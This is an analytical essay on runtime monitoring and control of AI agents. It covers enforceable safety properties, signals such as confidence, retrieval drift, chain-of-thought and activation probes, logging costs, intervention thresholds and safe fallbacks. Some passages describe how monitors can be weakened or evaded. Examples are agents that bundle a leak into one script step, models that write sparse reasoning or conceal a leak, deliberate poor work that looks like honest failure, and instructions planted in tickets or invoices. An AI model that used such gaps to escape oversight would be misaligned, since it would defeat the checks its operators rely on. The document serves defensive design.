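Runtime checks have limits too. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. Such a monitor can observe only the past of a single run, so it must be able to detect a violation after a finite number of steps. The violation must also be one that no later step could correct, or the monitor would stop runs that might still have complied with the rule.

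One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, which is nearly the same as the rule about reading a database and then sending an email. The monitor only has to store whether the program has read a file. It starts in a state called "no file read", in which the program may do anything. The first read moves it to the state "file read", in which it blocks every attempt to send.

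Schneider warned that such a rule works only if the definition of sending covers every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. This condition is hard to meet for agents that can write code. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes a script and then runs it as a single step. If the script reads the database and emails the contents, the engine may register only one harmless-looking step.

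#### "Never email restricted data"

A rule that emails must not convey restricted information, as people usually mean it, is harder to enforce than Schneider's rule, although it sounds like a safety property. Whether an email conveys restricted information depends on whether its text would have changed if the data had been different. A monitor can't check this because it records only the run that took place. Schneider concluded that no monitor of this type can enforce a rule about information flow exactly. Such a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one, such as "no external email after reading restricted data".

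The runtime rule in the example with 1,000 tasks was of this stricter kind, so it stopped 10 tasks to prevent 2 leaks. Kaptein and colleagues' leak score has the same fault, because it depends on what the agent has read and not on what the email contains. Checking at runtime therefore reduces the amount of useful work that is forbidden, but some is still forbidden.

#### "Eventually notify the customer"

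A monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce this rule. The agent could always send the notice on its next step, so no finite path breaks the rule. If the monitor stops the agent before it sends the notice, the customer will never receive it.

Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller might do except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver. The equivalent for a support agent would be a rule against closing a case before notifying the customer. A monitor can enforce this rule, and it is probably useful, but an agent can also satisfy it by leaving the case open forever.

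Ligatti and colleagues showed that monitors can enforce more rules if they can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. In one of their examples, a program that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back the program's actions while reporting them to the program as done, then releases them after the audit. Similarly, a runtime loop could hold back every change an agent makes to a customer's account until the agent has sent the notice, though the customer might wait a long time for the changes to take effect.

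This method works only for actions that the monitor can convincingly fake. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor cannot wait for the reply to a message before deciding whether to send it. So the loop could hold back changes to the company's own records, but not a question to a courier firm if the agent needs the reply to continue. Memory also limits the method. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), such monitors with a finite number of internal states can enforce only some of the rules that a finite-state machine can describe.

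Alternatively, the loop could insert the notice itself. This is easy for a standard message saying that the company has refused a refund. It is much harder if the customer is entitled to an explanation, because the loop would need access to the agent's reasons.

#### Adding a deadline

Many companies would replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as 24 hours. This makes the rule a safety property, because once 24 hours pass without a notice, the violation is definite and permanent. But a monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce the rule.

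Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), explained why by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logins for three units of time after a failure, because it can refuse the login. But it can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three units of time after a request, because the passage of time breaks that rule, and the monitor can observe time passing but not stop it. A loop with more interventions available could do better in practice. At hour 20, it could send a standard notice or pass the case to a member of staff, who would then have to meet the deadline.

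Hamlen and colleagues likewise found that Schneider's safety properties are only an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce, and that the actual limit depends on which interventions the monitor has and when it can use them. In one of their examples, a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. Once the program declares that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor will detect this, but two programs already have access. Similarly, when a runtime loop withdraws an agent's access to a database, the agent keeps what it has already copied into its memory.

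### Rules about many decisions together

Some rules apply to the combined result of many decisions rather than to a single action or path. For example, a lender may be required to avoid large differences in approval rates between groups, and no single decision can show whether it has done so. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, who all work at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, construct a case in which every decision passes its check but the overall result is discriminatory.

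They imagine two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. People in one group have thin credit files, so the lender's estimates of them are less certain. Each automated component that decides on loans subtracts a margin for this uncertainty:

cautious score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

where λ is a weight for how strongly the component avoids uncertainty. Suppose λ is 0.3, the uncertainty is 0.65 for thin files and 0.30 for full ones, and the lender approves scores of at least 0.45. Two applicants both have an estimate of 0.60. The one with the full file scores 0.51 and gets the loan, while the one with the thin file scores 0.405 and does not. The check on each decision asks only whether applicants with the same cautious score receive the same answer. They always do, so it passes every time.

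The researchers then simulated 200 such components over 400 steps, repeating the simulation 20 times. As the components gradually became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses, the gap in approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41, but the check on individual decisions recorded no violations. A test before release would have found a gap of 0.05, the limit the researchers had chosen. Nearly all of the disparity arose during operation, so detecting it required measuring approval rates then.

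In a second version, the simulation measured the gap continuously. Whenever the gap exceeded 0.05, the control mechanism reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 0.052. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the mechanism idealised because it had direct access to the true gap and acted without delay. A real bank may have unreliable information about who belongs to which group, and would also have to consider what the intervention costs its business.

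The components in the simulation were simple formulas, and the researchers don't expect the size of the effect to carry over to real lending. The effect also doesn't depend on having many agents. A single component using the same formula would also refuse applicants with little credit history more often, and comparing its approval rates by group would show this. The simulation is good evidence that checks on single decisions can miss a disparity, but much weaker evidence that groups of agents create new kinds of discrimination.

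Kaptein and colleagues' framework could partly accommodate such a rule, since the shared record Σ could include running totals of approvals for each group. The rule could then treat all the bank's decisions as one sequence and require that the gap over the last 1,000 decisions never exceed five percentage points. This is a safety property, and a monitor could enforce it by blocking any decision that would push the gap over the limit. But blocking a decision would leave that applicant without an answer, for reasons unrelated to her application.

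The inner loop could instead overturn the next refusal of a thin-file applicant. But it would then give different answers to people with the same cautious score, which the check on individual decisions forbids. A more consistent remedy is for the outer loop to reduce λ for all later applications, because the disparity comes from the rule itself, which every component is applying correctly.

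## The signals a runtime loop needs

Raj's O'Reilly article proposes four signals: falling confidence, policy boundary crossings, retrieval drift and escalating action. It does not explain how to measure them, and some are much harder to measure than others.

Boundary crossings are the easiest, because the violation score in Kaptein and colleagues' framework already measures them.

A company could measure escalation by having software record, for each run, how often the agent asks for a new permission, how many customer records it opens, and what share of its tool calls change something. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists similar warning signs, such as acquiring elevated permissions or reaching restricted interfaces. These measurements mean little without a baseline. Opening thirty customer records in one run is suspicious if the agent normally opens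 one, but unremarkable if its task is to notify everyone who bought a faulty kettle.

Retrieval drift can mean two things. The first is a change in the mix of documents the agent retrieves. If pᵢ is the share of retrieved passages that came from document i last quarter, and qᵢ is its share this week, a simple measure is

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

which is 0 if the mix is unchanged and 1 if the two periods have no document in common. If the returns policy's share falls from 40% to 25% while the warranty terms rise from 35% to 50%, D is 0.15. The second meaning is a growing gap between the documents the agent retrieves and the company's current versions. Raj's support agent suffers from the second kind. It can keep retrieving the same returns policy as often as before, so D could stay near 0 for months after the company had replaced that policy.

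Confidence is the least reliable of the four signals, although it looks easy to measure because one can ask the model for a number.

### Leading and lagging signals

A leading signal arrives early enough to prevent a violation, while a lagging signal arrives after one. The same measurement can be both. For example, a complaint about a wrongly refused return comes too late for that customer but may prevent similar refusals. The inner loop needs leading signals to stop individual actions, but the outer loop can rely largely on lagging ones.

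There is little agreement on which signals to collect. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, where participants described a lack of standards and said it was often unclear what to monitor. The report is therefore good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how well any method works.

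### Proposed actions and retrieved documents

Checking a tool call's arguments, such as the amount and recipient of a refund, takes little extra work because the software has to read them anyway. The check can be misleading if the arguments don't show what the action will do, as when an agent runs a script in a single step.

Monitoring only an agent's actions can also mislead when the violation lies in the agent's intention. OpenAI's tests, reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), indicate that a model's actions alone are enough to reveal many severe kinds of misbehaviour. But if a model did poor work on purpose, its actions might look the same as an honest failure.

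The origin and age of retrieved data provide an even earlier signal, because the agent reads a document before it acts on it. Recording the source and version of each passage takes only a few fields in the log. The origin shows whether the text came from the policy manual or from an outsider's support ticket, which may contain planted instructions. Dates are less reliable, because rebuilding the index from old copies may give every outdated document a new date. Comparing version numbers with a separate register of current policies is safer.

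Statistical drift detectors, such as one based on D, are harder to interpret. A new product changes what customers ask about, and therefore which documents the agent retrieves, without making its answers worse. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants also asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects drift measurements. Such a loop can distort them. If it withholds a document, that document's share of retrievals drops to zero and D rises, although only the loop has changed. The log should therefore also record interventions, so that analysts can allow for them.

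### Stated and computed confidence

Developers can ask a model to state its confidence, or compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common measure computed from these probabilities is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Companies that rent a model cannot always see these probabilities. *DualStake (2026)* adds that later stages of training can leave the probabilities poorly matched to the model's real uncertainty.

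A useful confidence signal is calibrated and discriminates between successes and failures. It is calibrated if stated confidence matches the success rate, so about 80% of tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed. It discriminates if successful tasks get higher confidence than failures. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time and always states 35% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which run to stop.

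*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents estimate success on 100 programming tasks. Three models attempted the tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated each attempt's chance of success. After reviewing the finished work, the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer gave an average estimate of 73%, while the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

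They also asked for estimates when a run was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, which is close to what Raj has in mind. Confidence fell as the runs went on, with Claude's average estimate going from 58% to 37% and then 17%. But confidence fell about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed. At the last checkpoint, the AUROC was 0.53 for GPT, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.52 for Claude. A loop that stopped every agent whose confidence had fallen would have stopped good and bad runs at nearly the same rate. The sample was small and newer models may judge themselves better, but a company would have to show that falling confidence predicts failure in its own agent before relying on it.

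Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination between good and bad work. Kaddour and colleagues told AI reviewers to look for bugs, which cut GPT's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate, from 0.42 to 0.30 but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. The instruction lowered GPT's confidence estimates equally for good and bad patches, so it didn't help GPT tell them apart. Rescaling the original estimates using the known outcomes didn't help with that either, but it cut the calibration error to 0.01 without a longer review. When Gemini and Claude were told to look for bugs, their estimates fell further on bad patches than on good ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

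Retrieval may make overconfidence worse. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model general-knowledge questions and measured its confidence in its wrong answers. That confidence averaged 0.88 without a search tool, 0.90 with one, and 0.95 after the model was trained to use it. On mathematics problems, where the tool ran code instead, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.97 without the tool to 0.91 with it and 0.89 after training. They suggest that noisy search results encourage false certainty, while running code gives definite feedback. This was a pilot study of one model, but it may matter for support agents, which depend heavily on retrieved text.

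*DualStake* trains research agents to report their confidence in the evidence separately from their confidence in the answer. The distinction fits Raj's support agent, which could be rightly confident that it had correctly applied an outdated policy. Without the policy's version number, though, the agent would have no reason to doubt the policy as evidence.

Training can improve the signal. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model at each step by

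1 − (c − Y)²

where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. Honesty pays best under this formula. If 70% of runs succeed, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average and stating 1 earns only 0.70. In three simulated settings (household chores, a text game and an online shop), training raised the AUROC from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85.

But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79 to 0.86, and beat the trained confidence in two of the three settings. An agent still working at step 40 of a task that usually takes 10 steps is probably in trouble, and a simple counter can detect that. The trained confidence still predicted success after Hathidara removed the effects of step number and length, so it did contain some further information.

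In live tests, the trained agent's confidence at its first step predicted which tasks it would fail. It was less good at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task. This suggests that confidence is more useful for passing difficult tasks to a person at the start than for detecting that a run has gone wrong.

Computed confidence did better than stated confidence before training, but after training its AUROC fell to 0.40 in the text game and 0.43 in the shop. Both are below 0.5, so the model now tended to be more confident on steps that led to failure. A company that updates its model has to retest such a signal, since it may have reversed.

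### Written reasoning and internal activations

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Before an agent acts, this text can show why it is about to do so. Usually a second model has to read the text, which takes a lot of compute at scale. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, at "significant compute cost".

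The same document reports that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well monitors can detect its misbehaviour, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In OpenAI's standard tests, a second model acted as the monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor was given Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both. OpenAI scored the monitor on catching misbehaviour and on clearing innocent runs, so it could not do well by flagging everything.

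Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw everything also did worse overall. Those that saw only the actions did better on Astra, though OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests and to Astra concealing a leak more clumsily in one of them. Monitors did worse mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When it wrote more, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in two of the test settings.

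Two other results help explain why the text has become less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a human 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. Astra was also better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 61% of cases and Sol in 16%.

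The decline means that innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of innocent conduct. It does not mean that Astra misbehaves more, since OpenAI also reports that Astra respects security and safety restrictions better than Sol. A loop could treat a nearly empty reasoning text before a large payment as missing evidence and ask a person to approve the payment. Training a model against its monitor could weaken the signal further.

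Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass intermediate results through the same layers several times and can therefore do more work before writing a word. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts fear other companies will take the technique further, until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, though it has not found the cause.

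A runtime loop could also get its signal from activation monitoring. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Developers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations from known cases of, say, deception, and then run it on new activations. The signal is available before the model has finished writing, and a small probe needs little computation. But only someone with access to the model's internals can use it, which excludes most companies that rent a model. A probe may also have learned some feature of its training examples that is unrelated to deception.

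### Complaints and measured outcomes

Corrections and complaints arrive after the agent has acted, often days later. They are easy to collect but slow to read, and they come from an unrepresentative group. A participant quoted by Rao and colleagues said people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Customers also rarely complain about errors in their favour. A company could get an earlier signal from behaviour it already records, such as customers rephrasing the same question or asking for a human.

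Measured outcomes, such as whether staff reversed a refusal on appeal, come closest to showing whether the agent was right, but they are the slowest signal. Rao and colleagues cite research that found the correct answers needed to check a deployed system's output are often late, expensive or never available. Appeals are also an incomplete record, because many customers never appeal.

Averages react especially slowly to rare errors. Suppose 200 customers a week answer a satisfaction survey, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a wrong refusal lowers a customer's score by 2 points. If 5% of customers are affected, the average falls by 0.1. The number of replies needed before the fall is twice its standard error is

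n = (2 × 1 / 0.1)² = 400

or two weeks of replies. If only 1% are affected, the average falls by 0.02 and n is 10,000, which takes nearly a year. This assumes that nothing else changes the scores in the meantime.

Workshop participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easiest to find. For example, response times are easy to collect, but a support agent can quickly give an answer based on the wrong policy.

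### Finding the outdated policy

Raj doesn't give details of the support agent's outdated policy, so suppose the company extends its return window from 14 days to 30 on 1 March, but the new version never reaches the index. The agent keeps refusing returns after day 14.

| Signal | When it would reveal the fault |
|---|---|
| Version of the retrieved policy, compared with a separate register | At the first retrieval after the change, before any wrong refusal |
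| Proposed refusal, compared with a separately updated rule | At the first wrong refusal, before the customer receives it |
| Proposed refusal, compared with the index | Never |
| Stated or computed confidence | Probably never, because the old policy is clear |
| Written reasoning | At the first wrong refusal, but only if the monitor knows the new rule |
| Internal activations | Probably never, because the agent has no intention to deceive |
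| Complaints | Days or weeks later, from customers who have seen the new policy |
| Satisfaction scores or successful appeals | Weeks or months later |

The version check gives the earliest signal and is one of the easiest to run. It depends on a register that somebody updates separately from the index, because otherwise a single failed update could leave both out of date.

The lagging signals also depend on whom the error harms. If the company had shortened the window from 30 days to 14, the agent would have accepted returns it should have refused. Customers would have had no reason to complain, and their satisfaction might have risen. The first sign might have been the cost of the extra refunds.

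### Logging costs, split records and privacy

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that few companies could afford to log everything their agents do. They imagine a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. If the bank recorded every model call, reasoning step and tool call, they write, keeping and processing the data would be impractically expensive.

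Processing is probably the larger part of that cost. Suppose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day in 40 steps each, and the text an agent works from grows steadily to 40,000 tokens over each task, averaging about 20,000. At four bytes a token, saving the full text at every step takes about 3.2 gigabytes a day, which is cheap to store. A second model that reads the full text at every step would process 800 million tokens a day, costing $800 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Reading each run once, after it has finished, would cost $40 a day, but the signal would arrive too late to stop any of the agent's actions.

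The records are also often held by different firms. One firm may supply the model, another the customer database and a third the payment service, and each sees only its own part of the execution path. Rao and colleagues note that firms may be unable to combine their records, because activity logs can contain personal data that they cannot legally share without consent, or because they have promised customers confidentiality.

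Even if firms share their logs, they need a common format. Srikumar and Nguyen want one that records which model ran, which tools it called and what data it accessed. The order of events also matters. If two firms' clocks differ by two seconds, a combined log may show an agent sending an email before reading the database when it actually read the database first. A system enforcing a rule against sending email after reading the database would then miss the violation.

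Logs create a privacy problem. To show that an agent did not leak a confidential file, a company may store everything the agent read, which puts a second copy of the file in the log. Recording only sensitivity labels avoids this, and Kaptein and colleagues' leak rule needs only the labels. But an investigator could not tell from them whether a particular email contained restricted data. Srikumar and Nguyen propose that the log format itself specify what gets logged, who may read it and how long a company keeps it.

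### Monitoring in proportion to risk

Companies cannot monitor everything closely, so Srikumar and Nguyen propose that they monitor most heavily where an error would do the most harm. According to them, companies now choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. This approach would also send fewer alerts to the human reviewers, who have to judge each one.

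The same idea can work within a single system. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect policy violations in its models' outputs, and these had added 23% to the cost of running the models. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on the small share that the light check flags. However, violations that the light check misses never reach the thorough one. If the light check catches 90% of violations and the thorough one confirms 95% of those, the system catches 85.5% of all violations.

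Srikumar and Nguyen also point to network security, where companies record perhaps one data packet in a thousand. For AI agents, sampling whole runs would work better than sampling steps. Software that logs a random tenth of all steps would record both steps of a two-step leak only one time in a hundred. Logging a tenth of all runs in full would capture one such leak in ten. That may be enough to estimate how often leaks occur, but it would leave the other nine unrecorded.

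Tiers can go out of date too. The agent that summarises meeting notes becomes much riskier once somebody lets it read board papers and email its summaries to clients. A company should reassess an agent's tier whenever its data or tools change. It could also run checks that use very few resources, such as comparing document versions, at every tier.

Another objection is that companies should contain agents with sandboxes and limits on what they can do, instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that such constraints assume one can predict the failures, while monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. That is only partly right, because taking away an agent's access to email also stops email leaks that nobody predicted. Monitoring also needs some foresight, since someone has to choose the signals and decide which agents are risky.

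Their reply is stronger for actions the agent needs for its job. The support agent must be able to refuse returns, so no sandbox would have stopped it from applying the old 14-day limit. For access an agent never needs, containment is cheaper and more reliable than monitoring. A company that has removed such access can spend its monitoring budget on the remaining permissions.

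## From a risk score to an intervention

When the support agent proposes a refund and the policy engine returns a violation score of 0.02, the engine needs a rule for whether that score is high enough to block the refund. The right rule depends on how much harm comes from blocking a legitimate refund compared with allowing one that violates policy.

### Setting the threshold

Let p be the probability that the action breaks a rule. If the loop lets the action through, the expected cost is p × C_missed, where C_missed is the cost of a missed violation. If the loop intervenes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false intervention. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

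(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a needless stop costs €1 of staff time and a missed violation costs €99, the threshold is 1%, and the loop should stop the refund. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 interventions would be needless, but the company would still break even. The formula assumes that a justified intervention always prevents the violation and costs nothing.

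It also assumes that the score is calibrated, so that about 2% of actions with a score of 0.02 break a rule. If the true share is only 0.2%, stopping 1,000 such actions costs €998 in false interventions, while letting them through would have cost €198. Underestimating the risk is more expensive in this example. If 5% of actions that score 0.005 break a rule, letting 1,000 of them through costs €4,950, while stopping them all would have cost €950.

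Kaptein and colleagues concede that current systems often produce severity ratings instead of calibrated probabilities. To calibrate the scores, a company would need many recorded runs in which people had marked the violations, and not enough of these exist yet. Kaptein and colleagues call this the central open problem of their framework.

A company can still choose a threshold without probabilities, as long as higher scores go with more violations. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for language-model agents, takes the highest score from each of a set of runs known to be safe, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of safe runs would exceed it. With 200 safe runs and an allowance of 5%, the standard calculation picks the 191st-lowest of these scores, which leaves 9 runs above it. DreamGuard sets separate thresholds for holding and blocking an action, and allows a smaller share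 of false alerts for blocking. Because the calculation uses only safe runs, it limits false interventions but does not measure missed violations.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) limits missed violations separately for each kind of field in a tool call. An email's recipient could then have a much stricter limit than its subject line. The loop can also refuse one field without rejecting the whole call.

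### A threshold that adjusts itself

A well-chosen threshold can become wrong when customers or products change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple way to correct such a setting during operation. Their method was for forecasts that give a range, such as tomorrow's volatility of a stock, where the range should miss the true value only a target share α of the time. After each outcome, the program updates its working error level:

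α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the last range missed the true value and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. A lower α(t) makes the next range wider and therefore more cautious. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, the values in their stock-market test, the first steps might be:

| Outcome | Calculation | New level |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.1000 |
| Range correct | 0.1000 + 0.005 × 0.1 | 0.1005 |
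| Range correct | 0.1005 + 0.005 × 0.1 | 0.1010 |
| Range missed | 0.1010 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) | 0.0965 |

One miss moves the level as far as nine correct forecasts move it back, so the level stays steady only if about one forecast in ten misses. A larger step size makes the level adapt faster but also swing more. In the stock-market test, a fixed level failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to its target.

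Gibbs and Candès proved that over T forecasts, whatever the data, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ)

With the numbers above, this is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 1.8 after 10,000. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the misses could still cluster in one week.

A runtime loop could use the same update to decide how readily it lets actions through, counting an error whenever it allows a violation. Only half of the guarantee would carry over. The long-run rate of violations would not exceed the target, because the loop blocks everything at its strictest setting. But the rate could fall below the target, because most actions are harmless even at the loosest setting. During a long period without violations, the loop would keep loosening until violations appeared, so a company would need to limit how loose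 it can get.

Gibbs and Candès also assume that each outcome is known before the next update. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed what happens when outcomes arrive τ steps late. If τ is 5, the sixth level depends on the first level and its outcome, the seventh on the second, and so on. The method then amounts to five separate sequences, each updated a fifth as often. The long-run guarantee still holds but depends on τ. A support operation with 1,000 refunds a day and two-week appeals would have 14,000 such sequences, each updated once a fortnight.

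*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) also analyses a version that keeps a single threshold and updates it whenever an outcome arrives. If the longest delay is d steps, the delay adds at most (d + 1)/T to the gap. For the same operation over a year, that bound is 3.8 percentage points, still several times a target of 1%. The paper's own method is for cases where staff can follow up only a limited number of decisions at once and never learn about some errors. It picks the decisions to follow at random and gives the known outcomes extra weight, so if staff follow one decision in four, each error they find counts as four.

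This kind of correction is harder when errors are discovered through complaints. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves a related guarantee that holds with late information only if the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. Complaints don't meet this condition, because customers rarely report errors in their favour.

Blocking actions also leaves a gap in the evidence, because nobody sees what the blocked actions would have done. A loop that learns only from the actions it allowed gets evidence of missed violations but none of false interventions. A company can fill this gap by having staff review a random sample of the blocked actions. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) deals with a similar problem in forecasting, where the program learns the true outcome only in some cases.

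### Choosing among interventions

Most loops can do more than pass or block an action. The table lists the main interventions, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Intervention | With a doubtful refund | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The refund goes ahead and the engine logs the score | A violation may get through |
| Add guidance | The engine gives the agent the current refund rule and asks for a new proposal | The model may ignore the rule |
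| Narrow tools or data | The agent can still read the account but can't issue refunds | Harmless tasks that need the tool fail |
| Ask a person | A manager approves or rejects the refund | The customer waits, and the manager may approve without looking |
| Pause | The engine saves the agent's state until somebody resolves the doubt | The saved information may go out of date |
| Block | The engine refuses the refund and ends the task | Harmless work may be lost |
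| Undo | The company reverses the refund afterwards | Some actions can't be reversed |

With more than two options, the loop should choose the one with the lowest expected cost. A third option might be to ask a manager, which costs €0.20. She catches nine violations out of ten and never rejects a harmless refund. Blocking a harmless refund still costs €1, and passing a violation still costs €99. If p is the probability of a violation, the expected costs in euros are 99p for passing the refund, 0.20 + 9.9p for asking the manager, and 1 − p for blocking it. Passing is cheapest below about 0.22%, asking is cheapest from there to 7.3%, and blocking is cheapest above that, so the loop now needs two thresholds instead of the single one at 1%.

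The price of €0.20 holds only if the reviewer has time to look at the request. If a company's agents take 40,000 steps a day and 3% of them need approval, staff receive 1,200 requests. At two minutes each, that is 40 hours of work every day. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers under this pressure may simply approve whatever they see.

*ProbGuard* (2025) offers some evidence on how guiding an agent compares with stopping it. Its monitor estimates the probability that a run will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a limit. In tests with household agents, guiding the agent by prompting it again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the task completion achieved without a monitor. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but reduced task completion further. Guidance is therefore a reasonable first choice when a missed violation is easy to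 repair, though it let through about a third of the unsafe behaviour in these tests.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) concludes from its literature survey that guardrails work better when they return feedback to the agent's planning than when they only allow or block actions. With that feedback, the agent can look for a permitted way to finish the task. It might instead find another forbidden way, so the loop has to check the new proposal too.

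### Fast and slow paths

Raj's second O'Reilly article proposes that agents take most steps without waiting for a decision. On this fast path, an agent acts within permissions that the company granted beforehand. It might search approved documents or reason through steps it can still reverse. The control plane keeps observing and can withdraw the permissions. Raj reserves slow paths, where the agent waits for a decision, for steps that affect outside systems or users, retrieve sensitive data, use tools in new ways, or turn an agent that only gave advice into one that acts.

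The threshold formula supports this division. If a false intervention costs €1 and a missed violation costs €0.01, the threshold is 99%, and few scores would be high enough to justify making the agent wait.

Raj expects slow paths to be rare, but they would not be rare for a support agent, because every refund and email affects a customer. The company could put refunds of up to €50 on the fast path. It would then need to limit their daily total, since a hundred €50 refunds cost as much as one €5,000 refund.

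If the control plane detects a problem on a fast path, Raj would first have it require more confidence from the agent, remove some tools, narrow what the agent can retrieve, or send the case to a person. It would halt the agent directly only when harm is immediate or irreversible. Requiring more confidence is the least promising of these measures, because agents' confidence separated good runs from bad ones poorly in Kaddour and colleagues' tests.

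### Why stopping needs a fallback

Halting an agent can leave its work in a dangerous state. Control engineers have an established answer, the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha.

The Simplex architecture has three parts, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, although engineers cannot fully verify it. A simpler, high-assurance controller can keep the machine safe. A decision module switches to the simpler controller when the first one's actions may lead to danger. It has to do this while the simpler controller can still bring the machine back to safety, and it switches back once the machine is safe and stable.

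The two controllers do not have to do the same job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to be a simple, verified way to keep or restore safety. A delivery robot's fallback might only stop the robot beside the path.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the same arrangement for language-model planners. A gate admits, changes or rejects each proposed action, and a certified fallback takes control after a rejection. In principle, the company can then replace the model without repeating the safety argument, because that argument depends on the gate. According to the paper, however, a widely used way of certifying such gates violates the conditions for doing so.

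For example, an agent might pay a supplier's €1,200 invoice in four steps. It reserves the money in the company's ledger, sends the order to the bank, marks the invoice as paid, and emails the supplier. Suppose the loop finds a planted instruction in the invoice and halts the agent after the second step. The bank has the order, but the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid, so another agent may pay it again. If the loop halts the agent one step earlier, the money stays reserved for a payment that nobody will make.

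A suitable fallback would be a short program with no language model. It checks the payment's status with the bank, using a reference number that every order must carry. If the bank has made the payment, the program records it. If the bank still has no record of the order after a set wait, the program cancels the reference, so that the bank will refuse a late order, and releases the reserved money. If the bank doesn't respond, the program freezes the invoice and alerts a member of staff. Engineers can test each case before deploying the program. A person still has to decide whether the invoice was genuine and whether to recall the money.

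The loop could also check the whole payment before the first step and then let all four steps run without interruption. This avoids half-finished payments, but the loop can't act on anything it detects partway through.

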